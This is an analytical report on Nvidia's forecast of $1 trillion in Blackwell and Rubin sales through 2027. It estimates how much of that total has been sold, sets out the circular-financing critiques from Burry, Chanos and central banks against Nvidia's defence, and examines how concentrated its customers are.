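# The customers and financing behind Nvidia's $1 trillion forecast for 2025–2027

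## What the $1 trillion forecast counts and how much of it has been sold

Nvidia is the world's leading maker of chips for artificial intelligence. Its main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which does many calculations at once and so suits training and running AI models. For the three months to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data center products.

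At Nvidia's GTC developer conference on 16 March 2026, Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, forecast "at least $1 trillion" of demand through 2027 for two generations of its chips, Blackwell and Rubin, according to Nvidia's keynote transcript (2026). He said he was certain that demand would go well beyond that and that Nvidia would run short. Two months later, in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress restated the figure as revenue, expressing "full confidence" in $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin sales from 2025 through calendar 2027.

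The Blackwell generation of GPUs made up most of Nvidia's sales in 2025 and 2026. Customers usually buy these GPUs as part of a larger machine, such as a rack in which Nvidia's NVLink connections make 72 GPUs work as one computer. Nvidia pairs Blackwell's successor, the Rubin GPU, with a new general-purpose processor (CPU) named Vera and sells the combination as Vera Rubin. Production shipments began in August 2026.

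Nvidia's sales can grow considerably even if data center construction does not, because newer chips could bring in more revenue for the same capacity. Engineers measure large data centers by the electric power they draw, and in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) Kress put the company's possible revenue from one gigawatt of capacity at $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. With Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, it was about $18 billion. A customer that builds the same capacity with Rubin as with Blackwell could therefore pay Nvidia 60% more.

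### Who the buyers are

Four kinds of buyer account for most of the demand. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest cloud and internet data centers, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. They use some of the chips for their own products and rent out the rest. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most advanced models and mostly rent their computing power. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are younger cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Sovereign buyers are governments, or companies with government backing, that buy AI computing for national use. Banks, drugmakers, carmakers and other companies also buy systems for their own buildings, but in much smaller amounts.

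Nvidia's accounts group customers differently. Since May 2026 the company has split data center revenue into two categories. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" (AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise) covers everyone else, from neoclouds to national projects. In the October quarter, Hyperscale revenue was $60.1 billion and ACIE revenue was $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. At GTC, Huang had put the five largest hyperscalers at 60% of the business. AI labs have no category of their own because the revenue is counted under whichever company owns the chips they rent. ACIE also includes some hyperscaler demand, as Kress said in August that hyperscalers were taking neocloud capacity to supplement what they built themselves.

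Reading Nvidia's filings also requires distinguishing direct customers from end customers. A direct customer is the company that Nvidia invoices, often a server maker or a distributor. An end customer is the company that owns and operates the installed chips. If a neocloud orders racks from Dell and rents them to an AI lab, Dell is the direct customer and the neocloud is the end customer. The lab is neither, although its rent pays for the whole chain of purchases.

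Nvidia reports the share of revenue that comes from each of its largest direct customers but does not name them. One accounted for 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, as EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) noted. That customer could be a server maker that sells to several cloud companies, or one large company buying for itself.

### Orders, forecasts and exclusions

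Nvidia's $1 trillion figure combines purchase orders with forecast demand. Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026) quotes Huang describing it to financial analysts during the same week in March as "high confidence, strong visibility, demand forecast, purchase orders of $1 trillion plus". A purchase order commits a customer to buy a stated amount, while a demand forecast is the customer's own estimate of what it will need, which it can revise. Nvidia calls the two together "visibility". Huang did not say how much of the total was purchase orders, so the common shorthand "$1 trillion in orders" overstates them by an unknown amount.

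He was more exact about products. The figure leaves out:

- Rubin Ultra, the version due after Rubin
- Feynman, a later generation
- Vera processors sold on their own, as opposed to those inside a Vera Rubin system
- chips from Nvidia's partnership with Groq, a company whose processors generate a model's answers especially fast

Huang wanted the new number to be comparable with Nvidia's earlier forecast, which covered only Blackwell and Rubin. When Nvidia gave that forecast, it sold neither Groq chips nor standalone processors.

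These exclusions make the forecast narrower than Nvidia's business, and the gap is widening. On the August call, Kress put demand for server CPUs at about $20 billion, counting both standalone and built-in ones, and said she expected CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028. It has also become less clear what the forecast excludes, because she described the Groq processor as part of the Vera Rubin platform on the same call.

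Networking equipment is the larger uncertainty. Huang's list of exclusions does not include the switches and cables that connect GPUs to one another, and they made up a fifth of data center revenue in the quarter to April 2026.

### The earlier $500 billion

At GTC, Huang compared the $1 trillion with a previous figure of $500 billion. The two figures cover different periods, so the increase does not mean that demand had doubled. On the November 2025 earnings call, Kress said that the $500 billion ran from the start of 2025 to the end of calendar 2026, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. The $1 trillion starts at the same point and runs a year longer, through 2027.

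Huang gave two dates for the earlier $500 billion forecast. He told the March audience that he had announced it "last year at this time", which would mean the spring of 2025, and a moment later spoke of the few months since GTC DC, Nvidia's Washington edition of the conference. The second date is right. S&P Global (2025) reported the figure in a research note of 30 October 2025, and Wccftech also traces it to the Washington event. Less than five months separate the two forecasts.

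By then investors were already expecting more than $500 billion for 2025 and 2026. Kress had told them in November that "the number will grow", and any amount Nvidia had since added for 2026 would leave less of the $1 trillion for 2027. Constellation Research reported that Wall Street took the $1 trillion forecast as a sign of weaker growth than it had hoped for.

### Revenue so far and the guidance for fiscal 2028

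Nvidia's financial years run about four weeks behind the calendar, so fiscal 2026 roughly matches calendar 2025. It began on 27 January 2025 and ended on 25 January 2026, according to the cover of Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026). Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $44.1 billion and $46.7 billion for the first two quarters. Revenue was $57.0 billion in the third quarter, and Nvidia (2026) reported $68.1 billion for the fourth, bringing the year's total to $215.9 billion.

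Sales have risen in every quarter since. The company expects sales of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, in the last quarter of fiscal 2027. That quarter has fourteen weeks instead of the usual thirteen, and the extra week adds roughly $9 billion.

Nvidia has given only a growth rate for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Kress first forecast growth of about 70% on 26 August 2026, when analysts had expected 44%, or revenue of roughly $570 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). She said supply constraints limited the forecast and customers' forecasts pointed to faster growth than Nvidia could deliver. On 17 November she raised the rate to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*).

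The growth rate rose five points, from 70% to 75%, and the base it applies to rose as well. Analysts' August estimates implied fiscal 2027 revenue of about $396 billion, and 70% growth on that gives $673 billion. With the October results and the new guidance, the base is about $424 billion, and 75% growth gives $741 billion. Most of the nearly $70 billion increase comes from the higher base.

The November guidance came during a brief change of leadership. Huang resigned on 12 November, Kress became interim chief executive, and on 23 November Nvidia announced that its board had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Kress repeated the 75% growth forecast on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). She also said that Nvidia's delayed full quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission was nearly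 complete. Until that report appears, the October figures come from the earnings release.

The table gives total revenue for all products, in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 (to 25 January 2026) | 215.9 | 215.9 |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | 81.6 | 297.5 |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | 96.2 | 393.7 |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter (to 25 October 2026) | 115.8 | 509.5 |
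| Fiscal 2027, fourth quarter (guidance) | 130.0 | 639.5 |
| Fiscal 2028 (guidance of 75% growth) | 741.3 | 1,380.8 |

On these numbers Nvidia will have taken in about $640 billion by the end of January 2027 and $1.38 trillion a year after that.

### How much of the revenue is Blackwell and Rubin

The $1.38 trillion includes everything Nvidia sells, so it can't be compared directly with Huang's $1 trillion. Nvidia does not publish a running total for Blackwell and Rubin, so outsiders have to subtract everything else, and some of the amounts they subtract are guesses.

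The firmest deduction is Edge Computing, Nvidia's line for gaming, workstations, cars and robots. It brought in $21.8 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, and Nvidia's published growth rates imply about $22 billion for fiscal 2026. Some of these products use Blackwell chips, but the estimate removes the whole line because Huang was talking about data centers. For fiscal 2028 it assumes $40 billion, an increase of about a third.

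Sales of older data center chips are harder to estimate. Hopper sales had fallen to about $2 billion by the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary by VectorShift, and they must have been much higher in the previous two quarters, while Blackwell was still taking over. The estimate assumes $20 billion for fiscal 2026 and $6 billion for fiscal 2027. The second figure allows for shipments to China, which Kress put at under 1% of data center revenue in the July quarter.

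For the products Huang excluded, the estimate treats half of the $20 billion in server CPUs as standalone sales and adds $1 billion for Groq chips in fiscal 2027. It allows $40 billion for fiscal 2028, about half for standalone Vera processors and the rest as a placeholder for Groq and the first Rubin Ultra systems.

One correction concerns dates. Huang's forecast stops at the end of December 2027, while fiscal 2028 runs on through most of January. Those last weeks would hold around $60 billion of Blackwell and Rubin sales at the guided rate. (There is a gap at the other end too, in January 2025, but it is worth only a few billion dollars.)

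| Billions of dollars | Sold by 25 October 2026 | Sold by end of January 2027, on guidance | February to December 2027, on guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 510 | 640 | 741 (full fiscal year) |
| Less Edge Computing | 44 | 53 | 40 |
| Less Hopper and older chips | 25 | 26 | 5 |
| Less standalone Vera, Groq and Rubin Ultra | 5 | 11 | 40 |
| Less sales in January 2028 | – | – | 60 |
| **Blackwell and Rubin** | **about 435** | **about 550** | **about 595** |

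By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold roughly $435 billion of the $1 trillion, leaving about $565 billion. If sales in the January quarter match Nvidia's guidance, about $450 billion will remain for the last eleven months of the forecast, or $9.4 billion a week. The guidance for the January quarter works out to about $8.2 billion a week, and at that rate the total would end up near $940 billion. Nvidia therefore needs sales to grow to reach the forecast, but by far less than the 75% it is guiding to, which would bring the total to roughly $1.15 trillion.

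By the same method, Nvidia's expected monthly sales rose by about 30% between the two forecasts. By the end of January 2026, seven weeks before Huang spoke, Nvidia had already sold about $175 billion of Blackwell systems. That left about $825 billion of his $1 trillion forecast for the 23 months to the end of 2027, or about $36 billion a month. The $500 billion forecast of October 2025 included about $115 billion of past sales and implied about $27 billion a month from then on.

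Most of the assumptions above could be wrong without changing the result much. Doubling the allowance for older chips, for example, changes the total by about $30 billion. Whether the forecast includes networking matters more, because networking was a fifth of data center revenue in the spring of 2026, up from about an eighth a year before. If Huang meant to leave it out, Nvidia will have sold only about $440 billion by January 2027, and even 75% growth would bring the three-year total to around $920 billion, short of the forecast.

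He probably did not mean that. When Kress described the Vera Rubin platform in August, she included NVLink and the two kinds of networking that Nvidia sells to connect racks. The earlier $500 billion forecast offers a better check. If networking is included, the estimate reaches about $515 billion at the end of December 2026, almost exactly when that forecast ends. Without networking, it reaches only about $410 billion, almost a fifth below the forecast. A shortfall that large seems unlikely, because Kress had described the forecast as on track and revenue that year beat the midpoint of Nvidia's guidance by $5 billion in the July quarter and nearly $8 billion in the October quarter.

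Rubin Ultra is a smaller risk to the arithmetic. Nvidia releases a new product generation every year, which would put the first Rubin Ultra systems in the second half of 2027. Vera Rubin made up almost a fifth of data center revenue in its first quarter of production shipments. If Rubin Ultra did the same in the quarter starting in August 2027, a strict reading of Huang's exclusions would remove about $35 billion from the total in that quarter alone. Nvidia would still earn that revenue, so the forecast would look weaker only because customers had moved to a newer product.

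Almost all sales so far have been of Blackwell. Vera Rubin contributed nearly $20 billion in the October quarter, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, a summary of the November call, and management described this as the fastest product launch in the company's history. That revenue was about what Kress had led investors to expect in August. Most of the remaining $565 billion will have to come from Rubin, which had been shipping for less than three months when the quarter closed. Kress said in August that every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and server maker had already placed purchase orders for it, and that she expected supply to be the bottleneck at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

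## Three views on whether the forecast is secure

People disagree about the remaining $565 billion mainly because they disagree about the buyers. Nvidia's executives describe a varied group of customers waiting for chips that are in short supply. Critics, the best known being the investors Michael Burry and Jim Chanos, describe a handful of companies spending money raised from others, some of it with Nvidia's help. Credit and equity analysts in the middle agree with the critics that a few buyers determine the total, but expect the largest of them to keep paying, at least for the next year or so.

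### Nvidia's case: demand exceeds supply

Nvidia's argument starts from the claim that customers want more chips than it can make, so it could lose some of them without losing sales. When the company gave its 70% growth forecast in August 2026, it put the growth in demand for its AI chips at 100%. "Our demand is much greater than 70%," Huang said, according to Gerut. On analysts' revenue estimates at the time, the difference between 70% and 100% growth was nearly $120 billion. If customers' forecasts are sound, they could cut their plans by that much before Nvidia sold fewer chips. But the forecasts may well be too high, since buyers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need.

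Huang attributes the demand to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He said an agent uses 15 to 100 times as much computing as a human user, depending on the task. *Jensen Huang pours cold water on an AI bubble* (Gerut, 2025) reports a broader answer he gave to talk of a bubble in November 2025. He argued that companies were moving ordinary computing from general-purpose processors to GPUs, that generative AI was replacing older software in search, recommendations and advertising, and that agents were adding to this demand. Search and advertising already make money for the largest buyers, so if Huang is right, much of the demand would survive even if the AI labs' newer products sold badly.

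Kress pointed to the variety of buyers. She said on the August call that customers other than hyperscalers "will represent roughly half of our data center business" (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Huang said that this half was growing by 100% a year. Kress also described a new source of demand, start-ups that run mainly on Nvidia's chips. Nearly 20 of them, including the makers of the coding tool Cursor and the design tool Figma, had passed $1 billion in annualized revenue, up from 13 in the last quarter of 2025. Venture capital investors had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, and about 70% of such money goes to computing.

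By her figures, that would be about $280 billion of computing in six months. Critics could use the same number against her, because the money comes from investors and will stop if they lose interest. The start-ups' revenue is better evidence for Nvidia, though it can also come from customers spending venture capital.

Kress says that if one large buyer pulls out, the chips it declines can go to another partner because Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable". She was speaking about the AI labs in particular, which she expected to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the coming year.

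Her last premise concerns Nvidia's support for its customers, which includes investments in AI labs and guarantees for data center projects. "We know some will call this circular financing," she said. "We see it differently." She said the labs have proven technology and fast-growing usage, and only a lack of computing capacity holds them back, so Nvidia helps them get buildings and power for which they already have customers. Benzinga (2026) summarized the company's position as securing the supply of infrastructure rather than financing demand.

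Nvidia helps neoclouds differently, by promising to pay for a minimum share of a data center's capacity, which reassures the banks that lend to the project. In return, it takes a cut of the rent above that minimum. Kress said that independent lenders still judged every deal on its merits and that Nvidia was "not making loans". She added that Nvidia gets paid twice, for the hardware and then through its share of the rent, and concluded that "our risk is limited".

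Some equity analysts agree with most of it. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives, a longtime enthusiast for technology shares, told Estrada that demand was "off the charts" and that AI was starting to make money sooner than expected. His one exception was the problem of debt and rising yields, which he said "is not going away".

Nvidia's executives, unlike their critics, have seen the order book, so their view on supply deserves considerable weight. Their view on whether customers can pay deserves less, because Nvidia can't tell from a neocloud's purchase order whether the neocloud will earn the money or still has to borrow it.

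### Burry, Chanos and Nvidia's memo of November 2025

The critics' case took shape during 2025. In June the short seller Chanos likened the leading AI companies to Cisco and Lucent, the networking giants of the 1990s (Fortune, 2025). Short sellers profit when a share price falls, and Chanos had predicted the collapse of the energy company Enron. In September Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley Wealth Management, told Fortune (2025) that she feared a "Cisco moment" for the industry within 24 months. She said the companies around Nvidia were "starting to become interwoven".

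Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, joined in that November. On the social network X, he accused several AI companies, including Nvidia, of "suspicious revenue recognition". He also criticized Nvidia's share buybacks and stock-based pay. Both men had money at stake. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia Rebuts Claims the Ghost of Enron Haunts Its AI Surge* (2025), Burry had disclosed large put options, which gain value when a share falls, and Chanos, who called Nvidia's dealings with customers "Lucent 2.0", was also using options to bet against the company.

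Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to stock analysts. *Nvidia rebuts critics in memo to analysts amid pushback campaign* (Reuters, 2025) described the memo as part of an information campaign on Wall Street and social media. Nvidia put Burry's posts first among the sources it wanted to refute, according to The American Bazaar. It also answered a Substack essay by a little-known author who had used AI to analyze its accounts. The author claimed that unsold inventory was piling up and customers could not pay, and compared Nvidia with Enron and Lucent.

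Yahoo Finance's *Nvidia Says It Isn't Using 'Circular Financing' Schemes* quoted the memo's two main arguments. Nvidia denied any likeness to past accounting frauds, saying that its business was sound and its reporting complete. It also said that, unlike Lucent, it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue". Vendor financing is money or credit support from a seller that helps customers buy its products. Lucent had lent to telephone companies that could not otherwise have afforded its equipment, and lost billions when they failed. Nvidia said that customers in a typical vendor financing arrangement repay the supplier over years, whereas its own customers paid within 53 days.

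The 53 days are good evidence that Nvidia was not giving long credit to the companies it invoiced, but they don't show where the money came from. A server maker can pay Nvidia on time even when its own customer, a neocloud, is buying the racks with a bank loan or with cash that Nvidia invested in the neocloud.

Chanos told Yahoo Finance that Nvidia was "putting money into money-losing companies" so that they would order its chips. He worried even more about debt. Some customers, such as Meta and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, were paying for chips with borrowing that did not appear on their balance sheets. Chanos said the AI market's real weakness was the credit and "arcane financial structures" piled on top of loss-making companies.

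Bloomberg's *Burry Defends His Nvidia Criticism as Company Pushes Back* (2025) reported that Burry stood by his analysis after the memo. But he rejected the comparison with Enron, which Nvidia had worked hardest to refute. "I am not claiming Nvidia is Enron," he wrote in his newsletter, according to Briefly's *Nvidia's Latest $2 Billion Deal*. "It is clearly Cisco." Unlike Enron, which hid its losses, Cisco was a real business, and its shares lost 78% of their value after the boom because its customers had built too much. Burry expected the same in AI, with "catastrophically overbuilt supply and nowhere near enough demand".

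Honest accounts do not protect against that. Gil Luria, a stock analyst, made a similar point about Nvidia's investments in its customers, which he called unhealthy but legal. *Nvidia's 'I'm Not Enron' memo has people asking a lot of questions*, the article that quoted him, accepted Nvidia's statement that it did not use special entities to hide debt. According to the article, Nvidia did not need to, because the neoclouds were separate companies that carried the debt themselves.

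Chanos also said that if the industry turned out to need less capacity in 2027 or 2028 than it had expected, "you could see orders begin to be canceled". Huang's forecast covers 2027 but not 2028.

Nvidia has changed its defense since the 2025 memo, in which it denied relying on vendor financing. By August 2026 Kress was acknowledging "the scale of this support" and arguing that it was a good use of Nvidia's money, though she still denied that any of it was lending.

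### The critics in 2026

By 2026 the deals were larger and the critics' argument had become more specific. Nvidia's chip sales depend on a few companies. Several of them, especially AI labs and neoclouds, lose money and rely on investors and lenders to pay for computing. Nvidia is one of those investors, and some of the lenders rely on its guarantees. Part of the forecast demand would disappear if outside funding stopped or Nvidia withdrew its support. Because the same investors and lenders back many of these companies, several could cut their orders at once.

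Nvidia acknowledged in a 2025 filing that a limited number of customers had at times provided a significant amount of its revenue and that this might continue (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Two mystery customers alone were responsible for nearly 40% of Nvidia's quarterly*).

Nvidia's backing also helps start-ups borrow at lower rates. Fortune (2025) reported in September that start-ups building data centers have often had to borrow at rates as high as 15%, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%. With Nvidia behind them, OpenAI and CoreWeave borrowed at rates closer to Microsoft's. On a $10 billion loan, the difference between 15% and 9% is $600 million a year in interest, which can determine whether a project goes ahead. Nvidia's support can therefore affect who gets a loan even if, as Kress stated, the company makes none itself.

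In June 2026 Burry argued that retirees might end up paying if a deal to supply xAI with 100,000 chips went bad, according to *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (Jander, 2026). The deal included a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own assets and carry the debt that pays for them, and Burry said an offshore insurer had taken on much of the risk. The same month, Chanos said he saw the "same setup" as in the telecom build-out of 1999 and 2000 (24/7 Wall St., 2026).

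The criticism spread in July, when newspapers reported that Nvidia might guarantee a huge data center project for OpenAI. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) described the plan as a cash-rich company propping up customers that were losing money. Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026) explained that OpenAI lacked an investment-grade credit rating, so the guarantee would let lenders rely on Nvidia's credit instead. Burry commented, "around and around we go". When Nvidia disclosed the final, smaller guarantee in its August filing, he accused investors of "whistling past the graveyard", according to Benzinga's *Michael Burry Points to Nvidia's $105B OpenAI Guarantee as 'Circular Financing'* (2026).

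Bill Birmingham, a managing director at Rex Financial, wrote in a note quoted by Gerut that the market had taken the smaller guarantee as a sign of "less demand and not less risk". Investors who read it that way are treating Nvidia's support as a source of its sales, as the critics do. Nvidia had also raised prices by about 15% to cover the cost of memory chips, which Birmingham thought was dangerous while customers still did not know what return they would get from AI.

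Also in August, Nvidia and several large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, put forward a plan to raise more than $500 billion of outside capital for AI infrastructure. *Michael Burry doubles down on Nvidia short after $500B chip deal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Burry called the plan a "Wall Street stunt" with "shades of Enron" and that the market strategist Ed Yardeni was also wary. Nine months earlier, Burry had said he was not comparing Nvidia with Enron.

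Three months after the announcement, none of the money had reached Nvidia's customers, according to *Michael Burry stichelt* (2026), a German report on Burry's reaction to the November results. This slightly supports both sides. Nvidia's record October quarter evidently did not depend on the plan, so demand without it was stronger than Burry might have expected. But if customers were counting on the money for 2027, they still have to secure it.

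Burry stayed focused on financing even on the day Huang resigned, when he said that the larger threat to Nvidia was how companies were paying for the AI boom, according to Duprey (2026) in *Michael Burry Says Nvidia's Biggest Problem Isn't Jensen Huang*.

### Warnings from central banks

Short sellers have an obvious interest in alarming investors. Central banks do not, and in November 2026 two of the largest raised related concerns.

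The US Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on financial stability included a section on data center borrowing for the first time in at least two years. The section covered Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Together, these seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They had another $2 trillion or more in guarantees of assets' future value and in take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for what it ordered even if it doesn't use it. None of this counts as debt on their balance sheets.

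The Fed was interested in who would lose money if demand for AI fell short. Developers borrow against the large companies' leases to pay for construction, and life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders end up holding the riskier part of the debt. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech in Milan that this could make a sell-off worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". When the Fed surveyed 23 market participants in early fall, 87% called AI a notable risk to the financial system, compared with 50% in May.

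Fed staff also described circular financing, the critics' name for deals in which a supplier's money returns to it as sales. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that chip makers often guarantee the future value of GPUs that secure a customer's loan and often buy shares in the same customer. The Fed concluded that the companies giving this support could lose far more in a downturn than the liabilities on their balance sheets suggest. That is hard to reconcile with Kress's statement that "our risk is limited", although the Fed was describing a group of companies and she was speaking only of Nvidia.

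The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says in its foreword, "Circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge." If some of the customer forecasts behind Huang's $1 trillion assume that Nvidia will help to pay, they are weaker evidence of demand than they look.

Two international bodies had voiced similar worries by May. The International Monetary Fund flagged circular financing among AI companies, and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, noted that these companies were turning to private lenders to fund data centers, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

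*How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) rebuilt the Fed's $3 trillion figure from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it consisted of their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. The total is also a maximum, since a guarantee costs nothing unless the partner defaults. Both points are fair, and the Fed itself cautioned against comparing the figure directly with debt. But the guarantees still come to about $120 billion, and most of that seems to be Nvidia's, since it disclosed in August guarantees of up to $108.5 billion.

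These institutions are concerned about losses to banks, insurers and investors, which could come years after Nvidia has been paid. None of them predicted that Nvidia would miss its forecast. But a lender that lost heavily on one data center would be slower to finance others, and Nvidia's future sales depend on that financing.

### The largest buyers can pay

One can accept much of what the critics say about concentration and debt and still expect Nvidia to reach $1 trillion. Dave Novosel, a senior analyst at the bond research firm Gimme Credit, made the core of this argument in August 2025, after Nvidia disclosed how much it had sold to two unnamed customers. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such concentration was "a significant risk", but that the customers had "bountiful cash on hand" and generated much more each year. He expected them to spend lavishly on data centers "over the next couple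 of years".

Nvidia had described the two as direct customers, so they may have been server makers, which do not have that much cash. Novosel's reasoning fits the hyperscalers that buy through them. Unlike the indebted telephone companies that bought from Lucent, the hyperscalers earn large profits from advertising, software and cloud services, so they can pay for chips before AI is profitable.

The Fed's report gives this view some support. Its staff thought that data center spending could soon grow faster than telecom spending did in the 1990s, but that strong cash flow had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow for it, at least until 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the $3 trillion supports it too, because it suggests that most of the commitments belong to the companies that will use what they have ordered. A company that has signed a long lease on a data center also has a strong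 reason to fill it with chips. The commitments that worry the Fed could therefore make 2027 sales more secure but increase the damage if demand fails later.

On this view, the near-term danger comes from weaker borrowers. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that the Fed's recent rate increase, and the expectation of another, have drawn attention to companies that borrow to buy AI chips. Higher rates do much more harm to a neocloud that funds nearly everything with debt than to a hyperscaler that pays mostly from its earnings. Ives's remark about debt and yields shows that even an optimist about demand can share this concern.

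The distinction between strong and weak borrowers is not clear enough to fully support the argument. Many of the weaker projects could raise money only because a strong company had signed a lease or given a guarantee. Lending to a neocloud is safer than its own finances suggest if a hyperscaler rents most of its capacity. But if its main tenant is a loss-making AI lab, repayment may depend on the lab's next funding round.

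Novosel, a cautious optimist, and the pessimists Shalett and Chanos had roughly the same turning point in mind, shortly before the end of the forecast, when Nvidia's quarterly sales need to be near their highest. Novosel's "couple of years" and Shalett's 24 months would both run out around August 2027, and Chanos named 2027 or 2028. Novosel was also speaking before the hyperscalers' borrowing took off. The Fed's qualification, "at least until 2026", suggests that his strongest premise has weakened since.

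Nvidia might still meet Huang's forecast despite a late downturn. The company's guidance would bring sales of Blackwell and Rubin to about $1.15 trillion by the end of 2027, so buyers would have to cancel or delay about $150 billion of purchases before the total fell below $1 trillion. Canceled orders for 2028 would hurt Nvidia badly but wouldn't affect the forecast, which ends in 2027.

### Where the views part

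Four questions separate these positions, and the evidence on each is different.

Nvidia may have fewer independent buyers than Kress's count suggests. She counts the companies and governments that acquire the chips, and finds them varied, but AI labs mostly rent chips, often from several suppliers at once. If two hyperscalers and three neoclouds all buy chips to serve the same lab, the plans of all five depend on that lab's prospects.

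Each kind of buyer's ability to pay depends on a different source of money. Hyperscalers draw on profits from other businesses, AI labs on revenue and new investment, neoclouds on loans, and governments on public budgets. Novosel's argument covers only the hyperscalers, and Chanos's is strongest for the labs and neoclouds.

The third question is how much of the demand depends on Nvidia's support. The total of its investments and guarantees doesn't measure this, because some customers would have bought the same chips without help, at a higher interest rate or a few months later, while others could not have bought them at all. The critics' case rests on the purchases that needed Nvidia's help, and Kress's defense holds only if there are few of them.

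Other customers might take the chips if a large buyer withdrew, but that probably depends on why it withdrew. If an AI lab lost ground to a rival, the rival would need more computing and might take over the order. If the lab could not raise money because investors had turned against AI, the next customers in the queue might have the same problem.

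## How few buyers the sales depend on

How concentrated Nvidia's sales are depends on who counts as the customer. Four of the companies it invoices accounted for nearly half of its revenue in the first nine months of fiscal 2027. Among the companies that own the chips, hyperscalers accounted for 56% of data center revenue in the October quarter. Sales can also be counted by final user, because a few AI labs rent chips from many of these owners, and the same chips can appear in all three counts.

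### The companies Nvidia invoices

US accounting rules require a company to disclose how much of its revenue comes from any customer that provides 10% or more. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers together provided nearly 40% of Nvidia's revenue, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. A quarter later, four customers were above the threshold, at 22%, 15%, 13% and 11%, for a total of 61%. Four were also above it in the first nine months of fiscal 2027, but each provided between 11% and 13%, so their combined share was 50% or a little less.

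Some of this fall comes from comparing one quarter with three. Large customers tend to buy in bursts, and a nine-month figure averages the bursts out. For example, the direct customer that accounted for 16% of revenue in the July 2026 quarter accounted for no more than 13% over the nine months, so its share of the other two quarters can't have been much above 12%.

The largest direct customer's purchases have stayed about the same in dollars. They were about $12.5 billion in the October 2025 quarter, or 22% of revenue, and averaged $12.7 billion a quarter in the first nine months of the following year, or 13% of Nvidia's $294 billion in revenue. Losing that customer would reduce Nvidia's revenue by about as much as before, although the rest of the business could absorb the loss more easily. The fourth-largest customer's purchases, meanwhile, rose from about $6 billion a quarter to nearly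 $11 billion.

Nvidia invoices some cloud companies and "AI model makers" directly, but many of its direct customers buy for someone else. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, for instance, assemble racks for the hyperscalers. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers based in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

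If a hyperscaler bought through three server makers instead of one, Nvidia's sales would look less concentrated, even though the same company would still decide how many chips to buy. Sales would look more concentrated if two hyperscalers chose the same server maker. A fall in the largest direct customers' shares of sales therefore shows that Nvidia relies less on particular companies to build its systems and pay its invoices, but not that more companies want the chips.

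Not all the large direct customers can be Taiwanese manufacturers, however. Customers based outside the United States provided 31% of revenue in the October 2025 quarter, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's filing. That share is too small to include more than two of the quarter's four large customers, so at least two must have been American. These could have been server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, or cloud companies that bought directly.

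### Who owes Nvidia money

Direct customers matter because they are the ones that owe Nvidia money. They owed $63.1 billion on 26 July 2026, up from $38.5 billion six months earlier, according to Nvidia's quarterly report. The company also discloses what share of these unpaid invoices, or receivables, each large direct customer owes.

| Date | Shares owed by direct customers at 10% or more | Combined | Three largest |
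|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | 22%, 17%, 14%, 12% | 65% | 53% |
| 25 January 2026 | 25%, 18%, 13% | 56% | 56% |
| 26 July 2026 | 22%, 14%, 13%, 11%, 10% | 70% | 49% |

The combined share rose to 70% in July mainly because more customers reached the 10% threshold. The three largest owed a smaller share than before, but the total owed had grown so much that the largest single debt rose to about $13.9 billion, from $9.6 billion in January.

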